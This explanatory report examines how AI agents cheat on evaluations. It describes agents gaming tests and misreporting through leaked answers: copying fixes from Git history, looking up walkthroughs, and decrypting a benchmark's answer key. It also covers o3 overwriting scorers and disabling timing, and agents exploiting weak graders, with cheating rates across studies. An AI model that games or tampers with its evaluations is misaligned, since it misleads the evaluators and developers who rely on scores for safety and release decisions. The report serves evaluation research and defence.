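# Secure test environments for AI agents, and independent review of how a model reached its result

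## What is an agent evaluation, and what does its final score record?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, with tools such as a command line or a web browser. In an agent evaluation, someone gives the agent a task inside a computer environment, lets it work, and checks what it hands in. Typical tasks are finding a bug in a program or a security hole in a server. Developers run these tests on their own models, and government institutes and outside researchers run them too. The scores influence which models companies release, which ones other firms buy, and where investors put money.

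In earlier tests of language models, the model gave one answer and a grader marked it, much as in a school exam. An agent may take thousands of actions before it submits anything. Yet Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that most agent benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a method of marking) still report only pass or fail. When CAISI, the US government's testing centre, asked for comments on draft guidance in early 2026, its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations as "only beginning to emerge".

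### One task from start to finish

In an invented example, a hotel's booking program bills guests for one night too few whenever their stay crosses 29 February. The agent receives the program's files and a short instruction to find the cause and repair it. It cannot access the twelve tests, which are small programs that each calculate a bill and compare it with the correct amount. Eleven tests cover ordinary stays and already pass. The twelfth covers a stay that crosses 29 February and fails until someone repairs the fault.

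The benchmark's author supplies all of this. The evaluator, who runs the test, adds a sandbox, an isolated computer system that should keep the agent's actions from affecting anything outside the test. The evaluator also decides whether the agent has an internet connection and how long it may work, and usually chooses the scaffold, which is the set of prompts, tools and control loop that turns a model into an agent. The model comes from its developer.

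The run begins when the scaffold sends the model the instruction and a description of the tools. The model writes some reasoning, called its chain of thought, perhaps noting that the billing code may use a fixed length for February. It then issues a tool call to open the billing file. The scaffold executes the call in the sandbox and adds the output, here the file's text, to the model's input. The model writes again and requests a trial bill for a February stay. The bill shows two nights, but the calendar shows three. The model edits the code and runs another trial. This continues until the model submits its work or the run reaches a limit on steps, time or money.

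The harness, the software that starts runs and records them, then passes the submission to the scorer. Here the scorer is the twelve tests, and the run passes if all twelve succeed. Other benchmarks compare the answer with a stored string or have a second language model grade it. The harness also stores a transcript of the run, with the instruction, the reasoning, every tool call and its output, and the submission. Kirgis and colleagues want the transcript to include the scorer's input, rubric and decision too, because a brittle matching rule or an erratic model judge can produce a misleading score even when the agent's behaviour is clear.

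| Part | In the hotel task | Who usually supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and task files | The request and the booking program | Benchmark author |
| Scorer | The twelve tests | Benchmark author |
| Scaffold | File and command-line tools, and the loop around the model | Evaluator |
| Sandbox and network access | An isolated machine, with or without internet | Evaluator |
| Harness | The software that starts and records the run | Evaluator |
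| Model and its reasoning | The system under test | Developer |
| Transcript | The stored record of the run | Evaluator, from whatever the developer lets it see |

The task files, tools, sandbox, network access and scorer together make up the evaluation environment. Responsibilities are divided less clearly in practice than in the table. Some benchmarks come with their own scaffold, and some developers build the handling of tool calls into the service through which evaluators reach the model. A developer may also add a system prompt, a standing instruction to the model, so it can take some effort to work out exactly what the agent was given. The developer also controls access to the model's reasoning. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, received the raw chain of thought and a guide to setting up OpenAI's own harness for its test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but other evaluators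 have had less access.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome, which is the state of the environment when the run ends. An agent may end by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. A scorer that checks the database, or runs twelve tests on the repaired program, is therefore much better than one that relies on the agent's claim, though it still checks only the final state.

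### Two passes that look the same

Suppose the agent attempts the hotel task twice. In the repair run, it reproduces the wrong bill, traces it to the line that always gives February 28 days, rewrites that line, tests a few other leap years, and submits. In the copying run, it looks around the project first and finds a later version of the program, in which the hotel's programmers had already fixed the bug. The benchmark's author had built the task from an older version and forgotten to remove the later one. The agent copies the corrected file over the broken one and submits.

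Both submissions pass all twelve tests, so the harness records a 1 for both the repair run and the copying run. The two runs count equally toward the final score, which is the share of runs that passed. The score does not include the reasoning, the tool calls or the order of events, which are still in the transcripts if anyone kept them.

It is tempting to blame the tests and ask for stricter ones. That would not help here. The copied file is the correct repair, written by people who knew the program, so it would survive a thousand tests as easily as twelve. What separates the two runs is how they came by the repair, and a check on the submitted file cannot recover that. (The example is invented but the weakness is not: users of SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark of real software faults, found agents retrieving information about the later state of the code.)

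People consult a benchmark to learn what will happen with the next fault, one that nobody has repaired yet. The repair run is good evidence of that, while the copying run provides almost none. The hotel's owner might reasonably not care about the difference, because the owner wants to know whether this fault is gone. The bills are right either way, and a human programmer who ignored a finished repair in the next folder would be wasting the hotel's money.

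### What people infer from a score

Kirgis and colleagues describe the use of benchmark scores as a chain of three inferences: that the score reflects the model's capability, that the capability will carry over to real work, and that the model will do that work safely. A pass or a fail is some evidence on each point but cannot by itself establish any of them, for a different reason in each case.

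The copying run makes a capability score too high, but errors can also make one too low, and the score alone doesn't show which kind it contains. Kirgis and colleagues reviewed the records of 13 models on τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark in which an agent works at an airline's customer service desk and must follow a written policy. They found faults in 25 of its 50 tasks. Nine had reference answers that contradicted the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors.

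They used a measure called pass^5, which estimates the chance that an agent succeeds at a task five times out of five. If *c* of a task's *n* runs succeeded, the estimate is the number of ways to choose five runs from the *c* successes, divided by the number of ways to choose five from all *n*. With exactly five runs per task, a task counts as 1 if every run passed and as 0 otherwise. Averaged over the 13 models, pass^5 was 20.8% on the full benchmark and 40.0% after the faulty tasks were removed. Those figures imply that the faulty half averaged only about 1.6%, so half of the benchmark was practically impossible to pass reliably, whatever the model's ability.

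This is strong evidence that the published scores were too low, but it does not show that scoring errors usually make scores too low. The search began with tasks that almost every agent failed, so it was suited to finding unfair failures rather than undeserved passes.

Even an accurate score can be a poor guide to how well an agent does real work. Programmers want more from a repair than passing tests, and Kirgis and colleagues cite a 2026 result that maintainers would refuse to merge about half of the SWE-bench solutions that pass. They also looked at 13 airline tasks in which the simulated customer pushes for something that the policy forbids. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly equal pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in. The sample is small and both models are old, but an airline choosing between them on the headline score would have missed this difference.

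Which of these two kinds of failure a problem belongs to depends on what the benchmark is supposed to measure. For example, a spending limit that stops an agent halfway distorts the result if the benchmark is supposed to measure the model's general skill at cyberattacks. If it is supposed to measure only how this model performs with this scaffold and budget, the result is accurate but may not apply to other setups.

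A pass or fail score leaves out the most about safety. In a hypothetical third run of the hotel task, the agent wipes the table of current reservations to get its trial bills working, then repairs the fault correctly. The run passes because the twelve tests check only bills. An agent that fails because of a small syntax error and one that deletes a whole branch of the project both score zero, though they are clearly not equally fit for use. Checking results also cannot reveal whether an agent considered deceiving its evaluators before answering honestly, since the result is the same either way.

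### Who runs the tests

Much of the public evidence on how agents behave under test comes from three bodies outside the developers.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced agents. Donations pay for most of its work. It takes no money from AI companies but uses large amounts of free model access from them. METR produced 12 of its 15 listed model evaluation reports in partnership with the developer. Its results inform decisions about dangerous capabilities. In June 2026, for example, METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for handling such capabilities.

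The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the British government, and the government's *AI Security Institute* page now lists it as part of the Cabinet Office. AISI tests leading models before and after release, briefs policymakers in Britain and allied countries, and advises companies on their safety decisions. It has reported funding of £66 million a year.

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives the centre's new name and its tasks, but its work on cheating appeared under the old name. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers, evaluates capabilities that could threaten national security, such as help with cyberattacks or biological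 weapons, and assesses foreign systems and their adoption. La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, an Associated Press (AP) article from November 2026, gives its budget as $10 million a year and reports that it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. The centre has still published some guidance. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* covers voluntary guidance that the centre wrote with two security agencies on incidents during AI training and testing.

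### What counts as cheating

All three bodies use the word "cheating" for what happened in the copying run, and they define it differently.

METR's definition covers a model that improves its performance by exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment, or by using strategies the task disallows, instead of solving the task within the expected constraints. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) defines cheating as an action outside the task's scope or explicitly against its rules, taken to reach a goal by a shortcut the task should not permit. This definition suits AISI's cyber tests, in which a model must break into a simulated system to find a hidden string of characters, called the flag. Because breaking in is the assignment, only the stated limits distinguish a legitimate run from cheating. Hamin and Edelman wrote for CAISI in 2025 that a model cheats when it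 exploits a gap between what a task should measure and how its author built it, and solves the task in a way that undermines the measurement.

The definitions agree on clear cases but differ on borderline ones, which affects any count of how often models cheat. Suppose an agent breaks the rules by searching for a stored answer, finds nothing, and fails the task. AISI counts the attempt as cheating. CAISI's wording requires that the model solve the task, and the rates that Hamin and Edelman report cover only successful solutions. Now suppose an agent must exploit a particular weakness in a server but instead crashes the server by brute force, and the scorer accepts the result. CAISI treats this as cheating even if no rule forbade it. Under AISI's definition, it would depend on how the evaluator had defined the task's scope.

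None of the definitions requires that the model meant to deceive anyone. METR's describes only behaviour. AISI applies the label "without necessarily implying deceptive intent", although its phrase "in order to" means that the action served a goal. CAISI gives the fullest reason in the background page to Hamin and Edelman's article on NIST's site, which is that the validity of a measurement depends on the evaluator's intent, not the model's. The score from the copying run is equally wrong whether the model innocently misread the instruction or set out to deceive, and equally unfair to a model that left the old file alone and failed.

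Requiring proof of intent would also be impractical, because evaluators have no reliable way to establish it. When AISI asked models about actions it had classed as cheating, the models often described them as allowed, and AISI grants that some of this may have been genuine misunderstanding. Task writers may also be partly responsible, since METR believes that the wording of instructions and of the scaffold's prompts can change how often a model cheats. If cheating had to be intentional, most of these runs would stay in the score as honest passes, which could change the result considerably. METR estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol can complete, half the time, tasks that would take a skilled human about 11 hours if cheating attempts count as failures, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. METR regards neither figure as robust.

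A definition of cheating that leaves out intent works for inferring capability from a score, because cheating spoils the measurement whatever the motive. But someone asking whether the model is safe to use would also want to know whether it understood the rule it broke. CAISI acknowledges this and sets aside a model's willingness to violate the spirit of its instructions as a separate and important issue. A count of cheating runs under any of these definitions mixes misunderstandings with knowing violations, so it is weak evidence about a model's character even where it is good evidence that a score needs correcting.

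## How can a model pass a test without doing the task?

In the hotel task, the run that copied its repair passed because the benchmark's author had left the answer in the project. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, call this solution contamination: the agent finds information that reveals the solution and that it would not have when doing the same job for real. They distinguish it from grader gaming, in which the agent satisfies the scorer without doing what the task's author wanted. Solution contamination usually produces a correct answer, as it did here, while grader gaming tends to produce faulty work that a better scorer could have rejected.

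### The answer is within reach

Cybench consists of 40 puzzles from past hacking competitions, and a pass should mean that the agent broke into a system and found the flag on its own. But competitors had posted walkthroughs of many of the puzzles online. CAISI found three passes by GPT-5 and one by o3, an earlier OpenAI model, in which the agent had looked up a walkthrough or the flag itself. CAISI had collected these runs for other purposes and discovered the problem only when it built an LLM reviewer, a language model that reads transcripts and flags suspect behaviour, and had people check the successes it flagged. Agents had also found a flag that someone had accidentally left in a task's configuration file, so blocking the internet would not have been enough.

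The bugs in SWE-bench Verified come from real open-source projects, whose programmers have already published fixes. A pass is supposed to show that the agent can fix the bug itself. CAISI had allowed internet access so that agents could install supporting software, but on two of 498 tasks o3 used it to read a newer version of the code it was meant to fix. CAISI's reviewer caught these cases too.

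Agents could also find the repair without a network connection, because it came with the task. Most programmers keep their code in Git, a system that stores every saved version of a project. To make a task, a benchmark's author usually copies the whole project and resets it to the last version before the repair. Gui (2026) explains in *Coding or Cheating?* that this does not delete the later versions. They stay in Git's storage until someone purges them, and an agent that searches the project's history can find the repair, along with the programmer's note describing it.

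Users of SWE-bench Verified discovered in 2025 that agents were finding repairs in the project's later history. The benchmark's maintainers had published the transcripts behind their leaderboard, and CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* says this let outsiders assess how the loophole had affected earlier results. CAISI searched its own records and found Claude Opus 4 reading later changes in some runs, though never the repair itself. The maintainers have since removed the later history from the task files, but older copies remained in use. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an audit by Cursor, which makes coding tools and has its own model. Cursor's copies predated the removal, and its auditing agent found Claude Opus 4.8 extracting repairs from project history in 9% of runs on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same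 type.

A copied answer does not prove that the model could not have found its own. When Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, revised that benchmark, they found that one frontier model had copied published solutions word for word on 351 tasks that it passed. They then blocked GitHub, the site that hosts the code, and 237 of those passes held up. The original score was therefore wrong about roughly a third of the copied passes and right about the others by accident. (Some of the difference may be ordinary variation between runs.)

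Blocking the internet doesn't work when the task is to search the web. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions about obscure facts, and a correct answer is supposed to show that the agent tracked the fact down. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 began with a legitimate search, then inferred that the question was probably from a test. It compared the question with known benchmarks until it identified BrowseComp, then found the published answer file. The answers were encrypted, but the key was in the benchmark's public code, so the model was able to decrypt all of them.

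Anthropic runs automated checks for BrowseComp answers that a model reached in unintended ways. In a correction to the Opus 4.6 system card, the report released with the model, Anthropic writes that an improved version of these checks flagged 11 answers from its multi-agent setup. Anthropic removed the leaks and reran those questions. Eight of the answers were still correct, so the score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%.

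The correction is tiny, but I would not judge the case by it.

Most contamination precautions guard against an agent finding an answer by accident. Here the model inferred that an answer key probably existed and searched for it.

### The agent can read or change the scorer

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, from June 2025, is an early public record of agents tampering with scorers. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The scorer compared the program's output with a precomputed correct answer and measured the running time. o3 submitted a program that found and returned the scorer's answer and disabled part of the timing, so it was scored as correct and almost infinitely fast. In other runs, o3 changed the comparison so that any output would count as a match, or replaced the scoring function with one that always reported success.

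METR noticed such cases because the scores were implausibly high. Its staff read the runs with unusual scores and then, for the three groups of tasks where they had found cheating, every run by o3. They found many more attempts, most of which had failed and so could not be detected from the scores. High scores could not reveal cheating on HCAST, METR's set of software tasks, because no run can score above 1. For those tasks, METR had another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, flag suspicious runs for staff to read. When METR compared the two methods on one set of runs, each missed cases that the other caught, so its counts may be well below the true number.

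Cheating was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks, as on HCAST. On RE-Bench the agent could see the whole scoring function, which made it easier to bypass and may have given the agent the idea of doing so. METR is not certain that this explains the difference, since the RE-Bench tasks may also be harder and the scaffolds differed.

An agent can also influence the scorer without touching its code if both run in the same sandbox. Dan and colleagues found agents that needed a software component, could not download it, and built a counterfeit outside the files they were submitting. The tests ran there too, used the counterfeit and passed. The researchers caught this by applying only the submitted changes to a fresh copy of the environment and rerunning the tests, which failed. The agent's repair would have failed the same way for anyone who installed it, because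 it did not include the counterfeit.

### The scorer accepts the wrong solution

In CVE-Bench, an agent must attack a server through one specified vulnerability. The scorer checks only for an effect on the server, such as a new file or a crash, not how the agent caused it. In one task, GPT-4o was supposed to crash the server with a specially formatted request. It overwhelmed the server with data instead, and the scorer credited it with an exploit it had never developed. CAISI's LLM reviewer found similar passes by o1, o3, o4-mini and Claude Opus 4 on the centre's internal version of the benchmark. These passes clustered on particular tasks, where several models had found the same loophole. This suggests that the design of those tasks mattered more than the traits of any one model.

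Coding tests can leave the same kind of gap. In one SWE-bench Verified task, a program failed an internal check when some of its data overlapped, and the bug report suggested removing the duplicates. o4-mini switched off the check instead, so the tests passed but the duplicates remained. CAISI found this type of pass in o4-mini's results on five of 498 tasks, including some where the model had written special code for the cases in the tests.

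It is harder to say when thinking about the scorer becomes gaming. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists "evaluator-aware patching" as a suspect behaviour, meaning that the agent reasons about hidden tests or the grader while choosing a repair. A human programmer who knows that a client will run certain checks also thinks about them, and the repair may still be sound. Such reasoning justifies inspecting the code, but without that inspection it is weak evidence of cheating.

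### The scaffold supplies the answer

Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests agents on command-line tasks and ranks them on a public leaderboard. Companies submit results from their own scaffolds, and a high rank is supposed to show that a scaffold and its model work well together. The Terminal-Bench team described three agents that came with or fetched material they should not have had. OpenBlock stored encrypted solutions in the program for its agent, OB-1. The setup for QuantFlow's agent, Pilot, included each task's tests folder. ForgeCode's agent starts a task by writing itself a file of notes, and in several runs it downloaded the solution and put it in that file.

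The team credits the benchmark's users with identifying these cases. It removed OB-1, and OpenBlock apologised publicly. It also removed Pilot, but invited QuantFlow to resubmit after the company said it had included the tests by accident when adapting its own code for the submission. The team set the scores of ForgeCode's affected runs to zero.

In a scaffold like OB-1 or Pilot, the model may do nothing wrong, because it is supposed to use the material it receives. Someone who reads only the model's reasoning and actions could easily miss the problem. They would also need to know what the scaffold added to the model's input.

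### Who is responsible for a false pass?

The Terminal-Bench team reserves the word "cheating" for submitters who alter the benchmark to their agent's advantage or give the agent task-specific information. When a model finds a loophole, the team calls it reward hacking. The distinction is useful even for people who, like METR and CAISI, call the model's behaviour cheating, because that behaviour may recur wherever someone uses the model. Cheating by a submitter discredits the submission but is poor evidence about the model, which might behave well in another scaffold. ForgeCode's case is hard to classify because the agent did the downloading, but it was following a routine the company had designed. The team applied the penalty its rules set for reward hacking.

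A model can also pass without cheating when the scorer accepts a wrong answer. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken* describes a task in WebArena, a benchmark of website use, that asked for the duration of a route. The agent answered "45 + 8 minutes" and the scorer accepted it, although the correct answer was 63 minutes.

Other errors make correct work fail, as in the airline tasks that Kirgis and colleagues reviewed. Dan and colleagues repaired or discarded 480 of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 tasks, though many of the repairs only adjusted grading files. In one task, the agent had to report the names of installed applications. The hidden test expected "Sample", but a reasonable reading of the instructions led to "Sample.app". In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. After they fixed the defects, scores rose by up to 12 percentage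 points, but the ranking of 19 agents hardly changed.

When a model cheats by copying a leaked answer, the evaluators usually share the responsibility, because they left the answer where the model could reach it. But some models don't use leaked answers they have access to, so the leak alone doesn't explain why a model cheated.

### Why models cheat without instruction

Part of the explanation is how developers train agents. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training rewards the attempts that pass an automatic check, making the behaviour in them more likely. If the training environment leaks answers, copying one earns the same reward as working it out. METR points out that a model receives no reward for its score in an evaluation, so it takes cheating there as evidence of a habit learned in training.

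*Maco-RL* (2026), a paper on training agents with a mixture of tasks, reports that models earned rewards early in training by retrieving fixes from Git history or copying existing implementations. The researchers then removed the leaks.

Gui tested whether models would look for an existing repair even when none was available. He gave nine models 20 difficult tasks from three large software projects, blocked the internet, and removed all later versions from the history. Nearly every model still searched for the repair, usually after getting stuck on a legitimate attempt. The only two tasks on which no model searched were trivial: correcting an email address in a file header and adding one label to an image format. CAISI had seen similar behavior, and failed attempts were much more common than successful ones. Some models edited tests that the scorer would restore before grading, so the edits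 had no effect.

Gui concludes that models learned this shortcut in leaky training environments. His experiment fits that view but does not test it, because he did not compare models trained with and without leaks. Models could also have learned to look for existing fixes from ordinary programming, where doing so is sensible. Some of the searches he counted may have been legitimate work, as he acknowledges for one task about a faulty build system.

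Gui's results for Claude Opus 4.8 deserve particular caution, because a clean record in one environment evidently does not carry over to another. The model's only flagged action was on that build task, and Gui infers that recent Claude models no longer have the problem. But Jain reports that the same model, at its highest effort setting, retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful runs on SWE-bench Pro. Cursor's runs used public tasks and had internet access, while Gui's used tasks that were not public and had no internet access.

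The general tools that agents need for honest work also make shortcuts easy to find. An agent that can install a package from the command line can also download the repaired version of a program. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes how this AI developer removed the leaked Git history from its agent's tasks, then found further layers of shortcuts, some of which no change to the benchmark could prevent. An agent can also start looking for a shortcut because of something it finds while working honestly. In one of Jain's examples, an agent tried to reproduce a bug using a copy of the program already installed in the environment. The bug did not appear because that copy was newer than the repair. The agent inferred that someone had already solved the problem and began to search for the solution.

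Unclear rules account for some cases. CAISI acknowledges that it had not told models to avoid online walkthroughs on Cybench, or to use the specified vulnerability on CVE-Bench. When GPT-5 searched for walkthroughs and GPT-4o crashed a server, they therefore defeated the purpose of the tasks without breaking the rules they had been given. Another CVE-Bench rule was too broad because it banned looking up "any additional information" about the vulnerability, although CAISI considered it reasonable to download the target's source code, as human researchers often do. Instructions can also add pressure to cheat. Jain found more attempts when Cursor told agents to keep working without stopping.

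But ambiguity cannot explain all of it. METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan for the graphics-chip task fitted the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time, though on some other tasks it reliably defended its actions. METR also tested several added instructions on another task, running each version 20 times. Telling o3 to solve the task as intended, or not to cheat, made almost no difference, and it still planned to cheat in most runs. Gui cites later audits in which naming the forbidden sources in the prompt reduced shortcuts. A specific prohibition may work better than a general instruction, although these tests used different models and tasks.

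Incentives alone do not explain why models cheat. METR pays people for high scores on the same tasks it gives models, and knows of only one person who cheated the way the models do. The comparison is imperfect because people have easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, which METR has occasionally seen.

Finally, some tasks are impossible to pass honestly. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built such tasks on purpose, with tests that conflict with the instructions. CAISI reports that some leading models cheated on most of them, and that more capable models generally cheated more. Ordinary benchmarks contain similar tasks by accident. Dan and colleagues counted 15 SWE-Bench Pro tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions and 141 whose tests required something missing from the instructions. If a developer trains a model on tasks like these, an attempt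 that follows the instructions may get no reward, while one that guesses correctly or looks at the tests gets the full reward.

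## How often do models cheat, and what does it do to the score?

Published rates of cheating range from 0.3% to 78%. Much of that range comes from differences in what researchers counted as cheating and how they set up the test, though models also differ.

### Three rates for one benchmark

Three teams have published cheating rates for Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles whose walkthroughs are online, and the rates differ by a factor of more than a hundred. CAISI found cheating in about 0.3% of its transcripts. Stein, Brown and colleagues, in an April 2026 study called Meerkat, found it in 16 of 464 passing runs, or 3.4%. Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, cite both figures and report cheating in 78 of their own 210 passing runs, or 37.1%.

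Kouremetis and colleagues at Dreadnode, a security company, gave 22 models from seven developers the same 23 medium-difficulty Cybench puzzles, once under each of three sets of instructions, for a total of 1,518 runs. No run could exceed 30 minutes or 1,000 steps. An LLM reviewer read each transcript, a program searched it for suspicious commands and queries, and a person settled the remaining disagreements. The team excluded 23 runs from the analysis because Grok 4.20 had mostly quit without trying. The 37.1% comes from the runs whose instructions did not mention cheating, in which 21 of the 22 models cheated at least once.

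The figures differ partly because CAISI counted successful cheating as a share of all transcripts, while the 37.1% is a share of passes only. By CAISI's measure, Dreadnode's figure would be 78 out of 506 runs, or about 15%. Dreadnode also found that models tried to cheat, successfully or not, in 33.0% of runs.

Internet access matters too. Dreadnode's agents had a web search tool, and 161 of the 167 runs with cheating involved the web. The researchers counted a search as cheating if the query named the puzzle or its competition, even if the agent never opened a walkthrough. So they recorded a cheated pass when an agent searched, found nothing useful, and then solved the puzzle unaided. The instructions for these runs did not prohibit searching, so some readers will doubt that using a search tool the evaluator supplied was cheating at all.

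The models were also mostly newer than o3 and GPT-5, the ones CAISI had caught cheating. Kouremetis and colleagues conclude that the true extent of cheating is an order of magnitude worse than earlier audits suggested, but their own account of the differences doesn't support that. They counted a broader range of behaviour in conditions that made cheating more tempting, and the older figures may have been about right for the models and methods used in those audits.

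The rates in AISI's July 2026 study fall between these figures. AISI used its own cyber tasks, which have a defined scope and rules, and had an LLM reviewer flag cheating attempts whether or not they succeeded. It ran five models 475 times each, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates: 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. AISI treats these as lower bounds because its reviewer can miss cases. With 475 runs per model, chance alone could move each rate by two or three percentage points, so the order of models with similar rates means little, but the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is probably real.

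After Dreadnode told models not to cheat, it measured rates of 8.5% and 18.6%, which are close to AISI's. This suggests that stated rules explain part of the gap between the two studies. An attempt to cheat may not affect a published score. AISI's staff read the transcripts behind its published capability results, and AISI knows of no successful cheating in them.

### Rates on other benchmarks

*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) audited 2,385 transcripts from 15 benchmarks with a method called HackDetect. An LLM reviewer looks for cases where the evaluation environment exposed a shortcut, the agent used it, and the scorer gave credit for the result. HackDetect therefore measures how often a score is misleading, which can differ from how often a model misbehaves. It doesn't count an agent that reads a hidden file without using it, but it can count one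 that has done nothing wrong if a faulty scorer credits worthless work.

One AutoLab task asks for the best possible sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts a list in order. The best design for lists of the size in the task is public, and the agent submitted it but showed no sign of having searched for a design of its own. HackDetect classed the score as misleading. Knowing the literature is hardly misconduct, but the score is weak evidence that the agent can discover such designs.

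The highest cheating rates were 67.0% on Frontier Science, a set of science problems whose solutions appear in published papers, and 66.7% on AutoLab. No other benchmark exceeded 21.7%, and on several the audit found no cheating. The Frontier Science rate covers only passing runs (331 of 494). As a share of all 960 runs the researchers started with, it is about 34%. For five other benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, the researchers audited only transcripts that already looked suspicious, so those rates can't be used to estimate how common cheating is across the whole benchmark.

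On 53 Frontier Science transcripts that people had labelled, HackDetect missed 9 of 38 copied solutions and wrongly flagged 2 of 12 genuine ones. The true cheating rate on that benchmark is therefore more likely above 67% than below it.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) drew on tests of public models and of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, METR found that 16% of successful runs on the hardest tasks involved cheating. Kouremetis and colleagues report that in METR's 2025 comparison, models cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST and over 30% of runs on RE-Bench.

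The widest range among models comes from Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CheatBench*, who planted the opportunities themselves. In one of their tasks, an agent must work out from visual clues where someone took a photograph, and the image file contains a pointer to the true coordinates. Noticing the pointer is not cheating, but trying to read the coordinates is. Across ten categories of task, the average rate ran from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for Grok 4.7. (One category, sycophancy, measures how far an agent shifts its estimates towards the user's views, so the average is not purely a rate of cheating.)

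Every CheatBench task contains a temptation to cheat, so these rates don't predict how many passes on an ordinary benchmark are false. Each model's rate also varies widely by type of task. Opus 5.5 cheated in 62% of the mathematics runs but never in five other categories. GPT-6 Astra never cheated on software repairs but always did on tedious calculations.

| Source | What it counted | Out of | Rate |
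|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Successful cheating | All Cybench transcripts | 0.3% |
| Stein, Brown and colleagues | Cheated passes | Cybench passes | 3.4% |
| AISI | Attempts | All runs of five models on cyber tasks | 7.8% to 14.1% |
| Secure AI Now, on METR's report | Passes involving cheating | Passes on the hardest tasks | 16% |
| Kouremetis and colleagues | Attempts | All Cybench runs without a warning | 33.0% |
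| Kouremetis and colleagues | Passes involving an attempt | Cybench passes without a warning | 37.1% |
| Shao and colleagues | Misleading passes | Frontier Science passes | 67.0% |
| Phan and colleagues | Attempts, averaged over categories | Runs with a planted opportunity | 11.2% to 77.9% |

The cheating rate depends on what the reviewer counts as cheating, even for a single set of transcripts. *Incident-Arena* (2026), a benchmark of agent reliability, has a language model give each run a suspicion score from 0 to 1. A run counts as an attempt at 0.3, which can mean only that the agent looked for solution files, and as an exploit at 0.85. An exploit is successful only if the run also passes. *OWE-Bench* (2026), an engineering benchmark, is stricter. It counts an attempt only when the agent's commands show that it meant to cheat, and a person checks every finding. Its count excludes eleven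 borderline cases.

A cheating rate near zero may mean only that few shortcuts were left. Poolside found that all four agent benchmarks it used for its Laguna models were open to cheating, through leaked Git history or web searches for the solution. It removed the history where it had leaked, then ran an LLM reviewer built to find these two kinds of cheating. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) reports no significant cheating in those runs. This supports Poolside's scores, but it can't show what the models would have done with the leaks in place.

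### What moves the rate

Some older comparisons suggest that training models to reason made cheating more common. Kouremetis and colleagues cite an experiment by Palisade Research in which models played chess against a much stronger opponent. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 hacked the game in 88% of runs, while the chat models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only when the researchers nudged them. Kouremetis and colleagues also cite a study by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, which found that reinforcement learning makes models more sensitive to what a grader rewards than to what users or developers intend.

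Newer models also seem to cheat more than those of 2025. On matched CheatBench tasks, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash found more of the planted clues than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did, and acted more often on the ones they found. The increase is partly because newer models are better at searching and partly because they are more likely to use what they find. GPT-5 still cheated in 95% of the photograph runs and in every run that asked it to factor a large number.

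Being more capable does not by itself make a model cheat more. Neither AISI nor Kouremetis and colleagues found a trend across the models they tested, and AISI attributes the differences largely to the details of training. Opus 5.5's low average on CheatBench fits that explanation. DeepSeek-R1-0528, a reasoning model, was the only model that never cheated in Dreadnode's study, and it passed at most one of the 23 puzzles whichever instruction it was given.

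How often a model cheats can depend as much on the scaffold as on the model. Phan and colleagues ran each of six models in its developer's own scaffold and in a general-purpose one. Muse Spark 1.3's average rate rose from 41.6% in its developer's scaffold to 96.6% in the general-purpose one, while GPT-6 Astra's barely changed. So a rate measured in one scaffold may not hold for a company that uses the same model in another.

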